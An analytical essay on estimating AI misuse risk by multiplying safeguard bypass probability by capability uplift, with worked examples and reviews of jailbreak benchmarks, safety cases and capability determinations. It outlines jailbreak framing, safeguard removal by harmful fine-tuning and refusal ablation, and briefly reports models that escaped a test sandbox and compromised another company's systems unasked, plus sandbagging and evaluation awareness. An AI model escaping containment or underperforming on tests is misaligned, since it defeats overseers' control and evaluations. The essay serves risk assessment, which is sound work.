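# Combining safeguard bypass rates with capability assessments to estimate the risk of AI misuse

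## What misuse risk depends on

Misuse risk is the risk that someone will deliberately use an AI model to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or developing a chemical or biological weapon. A model adds to this risk only if it can help and a malicious user can get it to help. Developers and government institutes test both conditions. They assess what a model could contribute to serious harm if it answered every request, and how hard it is to make the model answer requests it should refuse.

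Combining safeguard bypass rates with capability assessments is difficult. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) wrote that the field had no systematic way of estimating risk from safeguard tests, and they proposed one. Other methods use a cut-off, a combined score or a long chain of probabilities. The methods share a few basic terms, and most are variants of the same short multiplication.

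The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines for developers, defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how large it would be. According to the institute, misuse risk depends on the model, the motives and resources of attackers, the products that contain the model, and society's defences. Most serious harms require a series of tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them.

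Estimates of misuse risk start from a person with a harmful aim, so they leave out harm that a model does without a malicious user. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), describes such a case, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models in an internal cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to.

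### The attacker and what he could do anyway

A threat model describes who would cause a given harm, by what steps and with what resources. For example, it might describe a lone extortionist with little training and a few months to spare, who wants to get into a company's network and demand money. Clymer and colleagues describe a novice with less than $30,000, and they count the novice's effort as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. The cut-off matters because a shorter one would bring in many more attempts, most of them half-hearted and less likely to succeed. A count of attempts from one threat model therefore cannot be combined with a success rate from another.

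The baseline is what the attacker could achieve without the model. If one in a hundred such extortionists would succeed with a search engine and existing software, the baseline is 1%. Authors disagree about what it should include. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with conventional tools such as web search and public documents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines marginal risk as the risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The choice can change the conclusion, because a new model that is about as good as a freely downloadable one may look dangerous compared with a search engine but add almost no risk compared with the downloadable model.

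Uplift is the increase over the baseline that access to the model gives an attacker. If the extortionist's chance of success rises from 1% to 3%, the uplift is two percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to divide performance with the model by performance without it, which here gives 3, because a ratio has no units and can be compared across quite different tasks. But the difference matters more for estimating harm. A rise from one in a million to three in a million also has a ratio of 3, but it adds only two in a million to the chance of success. The ratio also becomes infinite when the baseline is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues sensibly treat that as a warning flag for a new capability, but an infinite ratio can't be used to calculate expected harm. Clymer and colleagues define uplift as a difference in risk.

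### The two measurements

A dangerous capability evaluation tests what a model could contribute to serious harm if it did not refuse requests. CSIS cites a study in which people without expertise tried to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus. Those with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of success of those with only the internet. Evaluators usually want to run such tests on the pre-mitigation model, the version without safeguards, which answers every request, because a model with safeguards may score poorly either because it cannot help or because it refuses.

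A safeguard is anything a developer adds to stop harmful use, such as refusal training, account bans, or a classifier, which is a separate program that reads requests or replies and blocks the harmful ones. A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. For example, a user might get the model to answer a forbidden question by hiding it inside a role-play. Developers employ red teams to test safeguards by attacking them.

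The most common measure of such attacks is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests, or of attempts, on which an attack gets past the safeguards. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models (which anyone can download) with 264 harmful prompts in eleven categories. The models gave unsafe responses 11.08% of the time to the prompts as written, and 18.65% of the time after the testers reworked the prompts with known jailbreaks. The second figure is in effect an attack success rate, averaged over models and attacks.

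Reported attack success rates depend heavily on what counts as success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that attacks in less widely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when a keyword search judged the replies, but 2.7% of the time when a language model judged them under stricter scoring instructions. Neither figure is a bypass probability, which is the chance that a given attacker gets the help they need.

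### The simplest formula

Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed. A one-in-ten chance of losing $5 million together with a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $50 million makes an expected harm of $1 million. For a single threat model, the harm that a deployed model adds is, at its simplest:

expected added harm = number of attempts × chance the attacker gets past safeguards × increase in success from the model's help × harm per success

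or, in symbols,

H = N × b × (p₁ − p₀) × D

where N is the number of attempts in a year, b the bypass probability, p₁ the chance of success with the model's help, p₀ the baseline chance, and D the harm from one success.

The middle of the formula is the amount the AI adds to an attacker's chance of success. The attacker gets past the safeguards with probability b and then succeeds with probability p₁. Otherwise, with probability 1 − b, he uses his other tools and succeeds with probability p₀. His overall chance is b × p₁ + (1 − b) × p₀. Subtracting the p₀ he already had leaves b × (p₁ − p₀).

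The formula makes three assumptions. First, it assumes that an attacker who fails to get past the safeguards is where he would have been without the model. In practice, he may have learned something from a partial answer, or he may have lost a month and drawn the attention of the police. Second, it assumes that the model doesn't change N, although the U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that a model can increase the number of people able to take part in malicious activity. If the model draws in M people who would otherwise not have tried, the total grows by M × [b × p₁ + (1 − b) × p₀] × D, because their whole chance of success is new. Third, it assumes that D is the same with and without the model, which would be wrong for an attacker who uses the model to attack a hundred companies instead of one.

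### Four cases

Suppose that 200 extortionists a year make an attempt, each success costs the victim $5 million, and the baseline chance of success is 1%. A capable model raises that chance to 11%, and an incapable one raises it to 1.1%. Weak safeguards let 90% of attackers through, and strong ones let 5% through. These figures are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Model | Safeguards | Chance of getting past (b) | Increase in success (p₁ − p₀) | Expected added harm per year |
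|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | Weak | 90% | 10 points | $90 million |
| Capable | Strong | 5% | 10 points | $5 million |
| Incapable | Weak | 90% | 0.1 points | $900,000 |
| Incapable | Strong | 5% | 0.1 points | $50,000 |

Estimating the risk requires both the attack success rate and the model's capability. If 90% of attackers get through, the risk could be $900,000 or $90 million, depending on how capable the model is. For the capable model, it could be anything from $5 million to $90 million, depending on the safeguards. Ranking models by attack success rate alone would rate the capable model with strong safeguards as safer than the incapable one with hardly any, although on these figures it is more dangerous.

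Everybody worries about a capable model with weak safeguards, and either measurement would be alarming in that case. When a capable model has strong safeguards, the risk depends almost entirely on b, which can change after release. Clymer and colleagues note that far more people will look for a way around the safeguards once the model is public, and that one of them may share a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly any harmful request with little further effort. An unchanged model can then move from the second row of the table to the first.

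If a model is incapable, its safeguards have little to protect against, at least for this threat model. Developers therefore set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which they say stronger safeguards are needed. An incapable model with strong safeguards is the least risky of the four combinations, but its high safety scores can mislead. Maple and colleagues advise reading safety scores alongside capability scores, because a system that does nothing is "vacuously safe". Their own results may include an example, where three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain prompts. One explanation they offer is that the models failed to understand the reworked prompts. Others include real robustness and errors in the judging.

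Developers can argue that misuse risk is low by showing that either p₁ − p₀ or b is small. They can present this argument as a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system's risk is below a stated level. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds. An inability case argues that the model lacks the dangerous capability, which means that p₁ − p₀ is small. Once a model has the capability, the developer can no longer make that argument and needs a case based on mitigations. For safeguards against jailbreaks, this means showing that b is small.

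### Each factor depends on the ones before it

The multiplication is correct only if each factor is conditional on those to its left. The bypass probability must describe the people counted in N, the increase in success must describe those who get past the safeguards, and the harm must be what those people would cause if they succeeded. Multiplying averages taken over all attackers can give a badly wrong estimate.

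In another example, again with invented numbers, ten of a hundred attackers are skilled and ninety are novices. Half of the skilled attackers get past the safeguards, but they could do most of the work anyway, so the model adds only one percentage point to their chance of success. The model would add ten points for the novices, but only 2% of them get past. The skilled attackers contribute 10 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.05 extra successes and the novices 90 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.18, for a total of 0.23. Across all hundred attackers, the average bypass probability is 6.8% and the average increase is 9.1 points. Multiplying these averages gives 0.62 extra successes, nearly three times the correct figure, because the attackers whom the model would help most are the least likely to get past the safeguards. With a different mix of attackers, multiplying the averages could underestimate the risk.

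The jailbreak can also change p₁. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) found that jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1% for the weakest Claude model tested and 7.7% for the strongest. A p₁ taken from the pre-mitigation model may therefore be too high for a weak model but about right for a strong one.

"Success" must also mean the whole harm, not one step towards it. The 4.7-fold odds in the virus study were for writing a protocol. Alongside that study, CSIS cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found that AI had no significant effect on completing a multistage task at the bench. The trial used models from mid-2025, and a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, so it doesn't prove that the uplift is zero. But it does show that a figure for written protocols can't simply be used as p₁ − p₀.

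The formula specifies which quantities an estimate needs and how to combine them, but not how to find their values.

### Hazard, robustness and risk

Hazard, robustness and risk correspond to different parts of the formula, though discussions of AI safety often use them interchangeably. A hazard is something that could cause harm. Maple and colleagues use the word for categories such as violent crime or indiscriminate weapons. Here, the hazard is what the model could do if misused, which p₁ − p₀ and D represent. Bengio and colleagues define robustness as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including under deliberate attack. For misuse, this means how hard the safeguards are to bypass, which affects b. Risk combines probability and severity, so it depends on all four terms.

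So a model outscoring virologists on a test is evidence about hazard, and a red team breaking a model's safeguards in an afternoon is evidence about robustness. Neither test measures how many people will attempt misuse or how often, and no test of the model can. The harm per success also depends largely on factors outside the model. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore lists threat modelling as a third input to a risk estimate, alongside dangerous capability evaluations and red-teaming.

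## Why bypassing safeguards matters little below a capability threshold

A jailbreak gives an attacker access to whatever the model can do. If the model can do little for him, that access is worth little, however easily he got it. The argument has three steps:

1. A model adds to a harm only by giving attackers help beyond the baseline.
2. Below the capability threshold for that harm, the model gives almost no such help.
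3. So a successful jailbreak of that model adds almost nothing to that harm.

The formula H = N × b × (p₁ − p₀) × D gives the same result. The bypass probability b cannot be more than 1, so the added harm cannot be more than N × (p₁ − p₀) × D. If that ceiling is acceptably low, nobody needs to measure b. The ceiling also implies where the threshold should be. If A is the most added harm per year that society will accept, a model is below the threshold when

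p₁ − p₀ < A / (N × D)

If the acceptable added harm from the 200 extortionists in the earlier example is $2 million a year, the threshold is an increase of 0.2 percentage points in their chance of success. A model that adds 0.1 points is below the threshold, and would add at most $1 million a year in harm even if every attacker got past the safeguards.

Developers mostly describe their thresholds in words rather than calculating them this way, but how much help counts as "almost none" still depends on the number of attackers and the size of the harm.

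### Google DeepMind's decision rule

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a procedure based on this argument. Threat modelling identifies the capabilities that an attacker would need from a model to cause a given harm. Evaluators then assemble tasks that represent those capabilities and choose a score that corresponds to the capability threshold. They test the model without mitigations, the paper's term for safeguards and related protections. If the model scores below the threshold, the developer needs no mitigations against that harm. If it scores above, the developer adds mitigations, and a red team tries to bypass them to test whether they are sufficient.

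The paper treats the capability test as a special case of red teaming. In both, testers try to cause a harmless substitute for the real harm and see how far they get. A real attacker may work much harder than the testers, so DeepMind gives its red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the mitigations.

Safeguards also block legitimate work, which is a reason not to put the strongest ones on every model regardless of its capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the extra checks on Astra, its most capable model at the time, will sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than the previous version. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as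 robust. If so, many of the requests that the old ones blocked were probably harmless.

### How a developer argues that a model is incapable

A developer who relies on this rule has to show that the model is below the threshold, which means making an inability case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the central claim of such a case as being that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could support this claim for cyberattacks, using an argument that does not involve safeguards.

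The template by Goemans and colleagues starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it down until test results can support each part. The developer first lists risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone without technical expertise uses the model to find or exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure. The model must not make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled class of attacker. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest risk models, because an AI model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

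The developer then chooses proxy tasks, practical tests that stand in for a real attack. The template uses "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must find a hidden string in a target system. One set tests whether the model can find flaws, and another tests whether it can exploit them. To set the pass marks, evaluators need to know how well novices and apprentices do with only an internet search. They then test the model, alone or with human help. If it scores below the pass marks, the developer concludes that it can't raise a novice to the apprentice's level.

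Every step requires an assumption, such as that the tasks predict success in real attacks. Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", reasons an assumption might fail. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly, so the paper recommends outside review. Tests also can't cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the developer must monitor how people use the model and be ready to take it offline quickly. The paper admits that harm could come faster than monitoring can catch it, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

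### The baseline moves

A baseline that includes existing models can hide a large total increase in risk. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by half a percentage point over the previous one, and the threshold is one point above the chance with existing technology. Ten successive models could all stay below the threshold while together raising the chance by five points.

Developers can avoid this by fixing the baseline, for example at what people can do with a search engine and no AI. The second model in the series would then reach the threshold. However, a fixed baseline ignores the fact that an attacker who couldn't use the new model could use an older one. A current baseline, which includes older models, is therefore the right one for estimating what a particular jailbreak adds, while a fixed baseline is better for judging how much AI as a whole has increased the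 danger. A developer who reports only results against the current baseline can truthfully call each release safe while the total risk keeps growing.

### Evaluations can miss capability

A low score may mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities. According to Goemans and colleagues, better prompts, tools such as a web browser, and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) can greatly improve performance. A government's hackers might fine-tune a model on a private collection of software flaws that no evaluator has. Goemans and colleagues recommend testing thoroughly and setting the threshold conservatively, so that a model can do somewhat better in the real world than in tests without becoming dangerous.

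A model could also deliberately underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be able to do this. More recent models often recognise when they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model, more often expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. Such suspicion isn't evidence of sandbagging, but Anthropic says it makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

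Even modest doubt about an evaluation can undermine the argument. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that its model adds 0.1 percentage points to the extortionists' chance of success, but sees a 10% chance that the true figure is 10 points. The expected increase is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.09 points, nearly eleven times the developer's best guess. If every attacker gets past the safeguards, the expected added harm is $10.9 million a year instead of $1 million. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggest attaching probabilities to the claims.

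When a developer can't show that a model is below the threshold, the best response is to treat it as above. OpenAI did this with Astra in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber capability, more than three weeks before OpenAI concluded that it had.

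### Other harms, and many small ones

A capability threshold set for weapons that could kill thousands does not apply to fraud or harassment. A fairly weak model can write convincing threats, so a jailbreak may give a harasser all the help he wants. DeepMind limits its paper to harms that could significantly damage humanity, though it adds that other risks also matter. The three-step argument still works when applied to a particular harm, but a model below the threshold for one harm may be far above the threshold for another. Developers therefore also test whether models refuse requests involving more ordinary harms. Anthropic (2026), for example, gave its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 control of a computer and asked it to do 112 harmful tasks, including surveillance and spreading harmful content. The model refused 82.6% of them.

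A tiny uplift can also add up across many attackers. If there are 20,000 extortionists instead of 200, a model that raises each one's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points can add $100 million of harm a year. The developer can in principle lower the threshold, but to keep the added harm below $2 million a year, the increase would have to be less than 0.002 percentage points, which no trial with a few hundred participants could detect. For common crimes, a developer can't rely on the threshold argument alone and needs safeguards and monitoring even if its tests show no uplift.

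The first step of the argument also assumes that the model helps only people who would have tried anyway. If an AI system makes extortion look easy and 200 more people try, each with a 1.1% chance of success, they add $11 million of harm even though the model has hardly improved anyone's skills. Goemans and colleagues recognise this gap and call for research on how AI could make attacks more frequent as well as more sophisticated.

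### Capability can rise after release

A developer tests a model with the tools and techniques available at the time. Users may later find better prompts, connect the model to new software or fine-tune it, which could raise its capabilities above the threshold. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how engineers in other industries allow for such changes by maintaining a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. An AI developer can likewise retest a model it hosts and add safeguards if the model crosses the threshold. Jailbreaks that seemed unimportant would then matter, and attackers may have saved some for a stronger model.

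This reply doesn't work for open-weight models, because once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't recall it or add safeguards to their copies. Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for such a model may need more foresight about future risks. The developer should leave a wider margin below the threshold and test what the model can do after fine-tuning, since users will be able to fine-tune it too.

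### A weak model that everyone can jailbreak and a strong one that few can

Suppose every attacker can bypass the safeguards of a model below the threshold, but only 5% can bypass those of a model above it. If the number of attackers and the harm per success are the same for both, the stronger model adds more risk when its uplift is more than 20 times the weaker model's. In general, if a fraction b of attackers can bypass the stronger model's safeguards, its uplift must be more than 1/b times the weaker model's to add more risk.

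In the extortion example, the capable model has a hundred times the uplift of the incapable one, so its safeguards would have to stop 99% of attackers for the two models to pose equal risk. If the capable model also lets attackers do more damage per attack, its safeguards would have to stop more than 99%.

A more capable model can pose more risk than an earlier one even if it refuses more harmful requests. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share it did not refuse was about a fifth of Sol's. If bypass probabilities fell by the same proportion, Astra would still pose more risk if it gave attackers more than about five times as much uplift. This comparison is rough because a share of test requests isn't a bypass probability and OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring.

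How much a safeguard's failure rate matters depends on how capable the model is. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. If Sol knew little biology, its answers to the other 34% would hardly matter. But OpenAI treats Sol as highly capable in biology, so those answers could matter.

### Where developers place current models

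Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. For CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capability.

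| Model | Date of determination | Developer's determination |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Treated as CB-1, below CB-2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Treated as CB-1, below CB-2 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Below CB-2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 2026 | High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry |
| Astra | September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity |
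| GPT-6 Cyber | November 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity |

Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below CB-2 because expert red-teamers found that the model struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature, and made errors that users without the relevant expertise didn't notice. Anthropic still gave it broader biology safeguards than CB-1 alone would require, which leaves a margin for error. Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model that is less capable, got narrower safeguards. But Anthropic treats even Haiku 5.5 as CB-1, so the company no longer uses the threshold argument to dismiss jailbreaks that help with known weapons.

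The CB-2 decisions are harder to check. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the Mythos 5.2 system card, thezvi agreed that the model was below CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have put it above. The threshold can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its safety policy. Outsiders can learn little from a determination unless they know both how the threshold is worded and what result would cross it.

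OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February 2026, and within a year it had treated another, Astra, as Critical. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from only a general goal. OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 models says that Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but did not reach this threshold. Astra, which did reach it, found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers. OpenAI can no longer argue that these models are safe because they lack the ability to carry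 out cyberattacks.

### The evidence on biological weapons

In 2024, it was much less clear whether any model had crossed a biological threshold. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) reviewed the published studies and concluded that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with the internet. If that conclusion was right, jailbreaking those models for biological information added little risk.

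One early study reported that AI could make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but it involved only a few small groups of students and did not compare AI with internet access. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, then gave some of its 45 participants an AI model as well as the internet, and their attack plans did not score significantly higher than those of participants with only the internet. OpenAI found no statistically significant uplift among 100 participants, half of them biology PhDs. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving full statistical details.

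Peppin and colleagues also point out that obtaining information is only an early step towards an attack. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skills, and must then release the agent successfully. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials.

This was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, but the evidence was weak. A study with 45 participants can easily miss a moderate effect, and the review noted the small samples. The models were also much less capable than today's. By July 2025, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry and activating the matching safeguards, according to the *ChatGPT agent System Card*. The later study of novices writing virus-recovery protocols is stronger evidence that models can give more help than the internet alone.

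Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 also suggest that it helps substantially with research. In the system card passages that thezvi quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. However, no submission has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The time savings are estimates, which are weaker evidence than a measured difference between people with and without the model.

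Evidence is also growing that people with relevant skills may try to misuse models. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support weapons development. The report helps in estimating the number of possible attackers, but it doesn't establish how much Claude helped the scientists.

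Peppin and colleagues' conclusion about access to information now looks out of date, but their point about laboratory work has held up better, since the 153-participant trial showed no significant effect. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident that any model passes CB-1, but it treats its models as though they do. It believes that with its safeguards the catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons is "low but not negligible".

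## Combining a capability score and a bypass score in one number

A capability threshold only sorts models into those below it and those above it. To compare two models above the threshold, or to follow one developer's models over time, researchers have to consider both what each model can do and how easily an attacker can get it to help. Several groups combine the two in a single number. These numbers are easier to calculate than H = N × b × (p₁ − p₀) × D because researchers need only test results, not estimates of how many attackers there are or how much damage each would do. For the same reason, the numbers measure danger only in a loose sense and are not estimates of expected harm.

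### Accuracy times compliance

The simplest method is to multiply. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define a model's effective dangerous capability as its capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. They estimate it as

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of test questions on hazardous subjects that the model gets right. Compliance is the share of harmful requests that it answers instead of refusing. Multiplying the two gives a single score. The "safety gap" is this score for a model without its safeguards minus the score for the same model as released.

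The toolkit comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and covers open-weight models. A determined attacker will have the version of such a model without safeguards.

Ideally, researchers would ask a model realistic dangerous questions and have experts mark the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such test and point out that publishing one could itself be dangerous. They use two separate sets of questions instead.

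The toolkit measures accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless but test knowledge related to dangerous work. The toolkit checks which of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability as the start of its reply, so a model that would have refused still gets credit for knowing the answer.

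Compliance is measured with open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. A language model wrote the questions, and a classifier removed the ones it labelled safe, leaving 1,111. The set has no reference answers, so the automated grader judges whether a reply complies with the request, not whether it is correct.

The toolkit offers two ways to remove safeguards. The first is to fine-tune the model on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant replies. The second, refusal ablation, requires no training. Researchers compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, find a pattern associated with refusal, and edit the model so it can no longer produce that pattern.

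### The figures by model size

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, whose count roughly measures its size). The table shows their biology results for Llama, with products calculated from their reported accuracy and compliance.

| Parameters | Accuracy as released | Compliance as released | Product as released | Compliance after harmful fine-tuning | Product after harmful fine-tuning | Product after refusal ablation |
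|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 3 billion | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 405 billion | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.68 | No result |

As released, the largest model looks about as safe as the smallest, but after fine-tuning on 51 examples, its score is twice as high. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers removed the safeguards, which suggests that Meta's safety training taught the models to withhold information but did not remove it. Chemistry and cybersecurity show the same pattern. Between the smallest and the largest Llama model, the product after harmful fine-tuning rises from 0.22 to 0.64 in chemistry and from 0.21 to 0.54 in cybersecurity.

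The paper concludes that the safety gap widens as models get larger. The gap is wider for the largest model in the table than for the smallest, but it doesn't grow at every step. After harmful fine-tuning, it is 0.53 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.49 for the 70-billion-parameter one, because the larger model already complied with 18% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. The larger model has the higher product of capability and bypass scores both before and after fine-tuning, yet it has the smaller gap. The gap measures how much the safeguards lowered that product, so it's a poor way to rank models by danger. For open-weight models, the product after safeguard removal is more useful.

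As released, the smallest Qwen model complied with 74% of the biology requests. Harmful fine-tuning made it less accurate on the questions and less compliant, so its gap is negative. The largest Qwen model complied with 21% as released and 92% after harmful fine-tuning, which raised the product of its capability score and compliance rate from 0.18 to 0.77.

The researchers also tested whether someone could remove the safeguards by accident. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50 safe replies, many of them explicit refusals of harmful requests. Its compliance with the biology requests rose from 0% to 74%. A business that adapts an open-weight model for an innocent purpose could therefore end up offering the public a version with much weaker safeguards.

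A score of 0.68 doesn't mean twice the danger of 0.33, partly because models can get questions right by guessing. With four options per question, a model with no relevant knowledge that never refuses would score about 0.25. The usual correction is to subtract 0.25 from the accuracy and divide the result by 0.75. On the cybersecurity questions, this lowers the accuracy of the smallest Llama model from 0.36 to 0.15 and that of the largest from 0.62 to 0.49. The largest model's accuracy is then more than three times that of the smallest, compared with 1.7 times before the correction.

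A more serious problem is that nobody knows how accuracy on these questions translates into uplift. A rise from 0.57 to 0.85 might not change a novice's chance of success, or it might move the model past a capability threshold. Dombrowski and colleagues call their number a proxy and note that it will be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones in WMDP.

### When a product of averages misleads

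Suppose a model knows the answers to five of ten hazardous questions and refuses five of the ten. Its accuracy and compliance rate are both 0.5, so their product is 0.25. But the share of questions on which an attacker gets a correct answer depends on which five the model refuses. That share is 0 if it refuses the five it knows, and 0.5 if it refuses the five it doesn't know. The product is correct only if the model's refusals are statistically independent of whether it knows the answer.

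In general, if a is the accuracy and c the compliance on the same set of questions, the true share of correct answers given lies between

max(0, a + c − 1) and min(a, c)

The lower limit applies when the model refuses the questions it would answer correctly, and the upper limit when it refuses the ones it would get wrong. The range is narrow when compliance is close to 0 or 1. With an accuracy of 0.85 and a compliance of 0.03, as for the largest Llama model on release, the true share would be between 0 and 0.03, so the product can't be far wrong. With the smallest model's accuracy of 0.57 and its compliance of 0.58 after harmful fine-tuning, the true share could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.57, and the product, 0.33, is a guess near the middle.

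The product of the two scores can be too high or too low, and it isn't obvious which is more common. A classifier that reads replies might block the detailed, correct ones and let the vague ones through, which would make the product too high. Refusal training might work best on the most alarming questions, which may also be the hardest. The model would then refuse mostly questions it couldn't have answered anyway, and the product would be too low.

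The Safety Gap Toolkit can't show whether a model will answer the dangerous questions it knows the answers to, because it measures accuracy and compliance on different questions. Multiplying the two scores assumes that the model knows as much about the dangerous questions as about the harmless ones, and that its refusals are unrelated to its knowledge. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* describes a chemistry study in which FAR.AI came closer to a direct test. FAR.AI took WMDP chemistry questions that a classifier had labelled dangerous and reworded them as open-ended requests. With this design, researchers could check for each question whether the model both knew the answer and was willing to give it, but FAR.AI still multiplied overall accuracy by overall compliance.

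To fix this, researchers should score each reply as a whole, giving credit only if it is both compliant and correct, and then average the scores. This is difficult in practice because someone has to know the correct answers to dangerous questions and keep them secret.

### An index, or two scores side by side

Formulas other than multiplication can also combine two scores into an index, and different formulas can rank the same models differently. *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reports on one such index from the organisation's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The platform gives each model a Capability Score and a Safety Score and uses them to produce a Risk Index, which rises with higher capability and falls with better safety.

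The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers. Over the preceding year, the highest Risk Index that any model had reached rose by these amounts:

| Domain | Rise in the highest Risk Index |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |
| Loss of control | 50% |

The last of these concerns models that act against their operators' wishes, which is a danger even without a malicious user.

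A running record like this can only rise or stay level. The indices of the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell in all three misuse domains, but the record shows none of the later improvement. Leaving it out makes sense if attackers can keep using the worst model, as they can when its weights are public, but it makes the record less useful for judging whether developers are becoming more careful.

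The size of the rise also depends on which tests go into the index. In the same year, the best score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions rose 28%, from 68.9 to 88.0, while the best score on a test of exploiting software flaws rose 66%, from 55.4 to 91.7. Safety scores also depend on the choice of tests. On one set of harmful biology prompts, 40% of the models refused more than four-fifths of the requests, compared with only 15% on another set.

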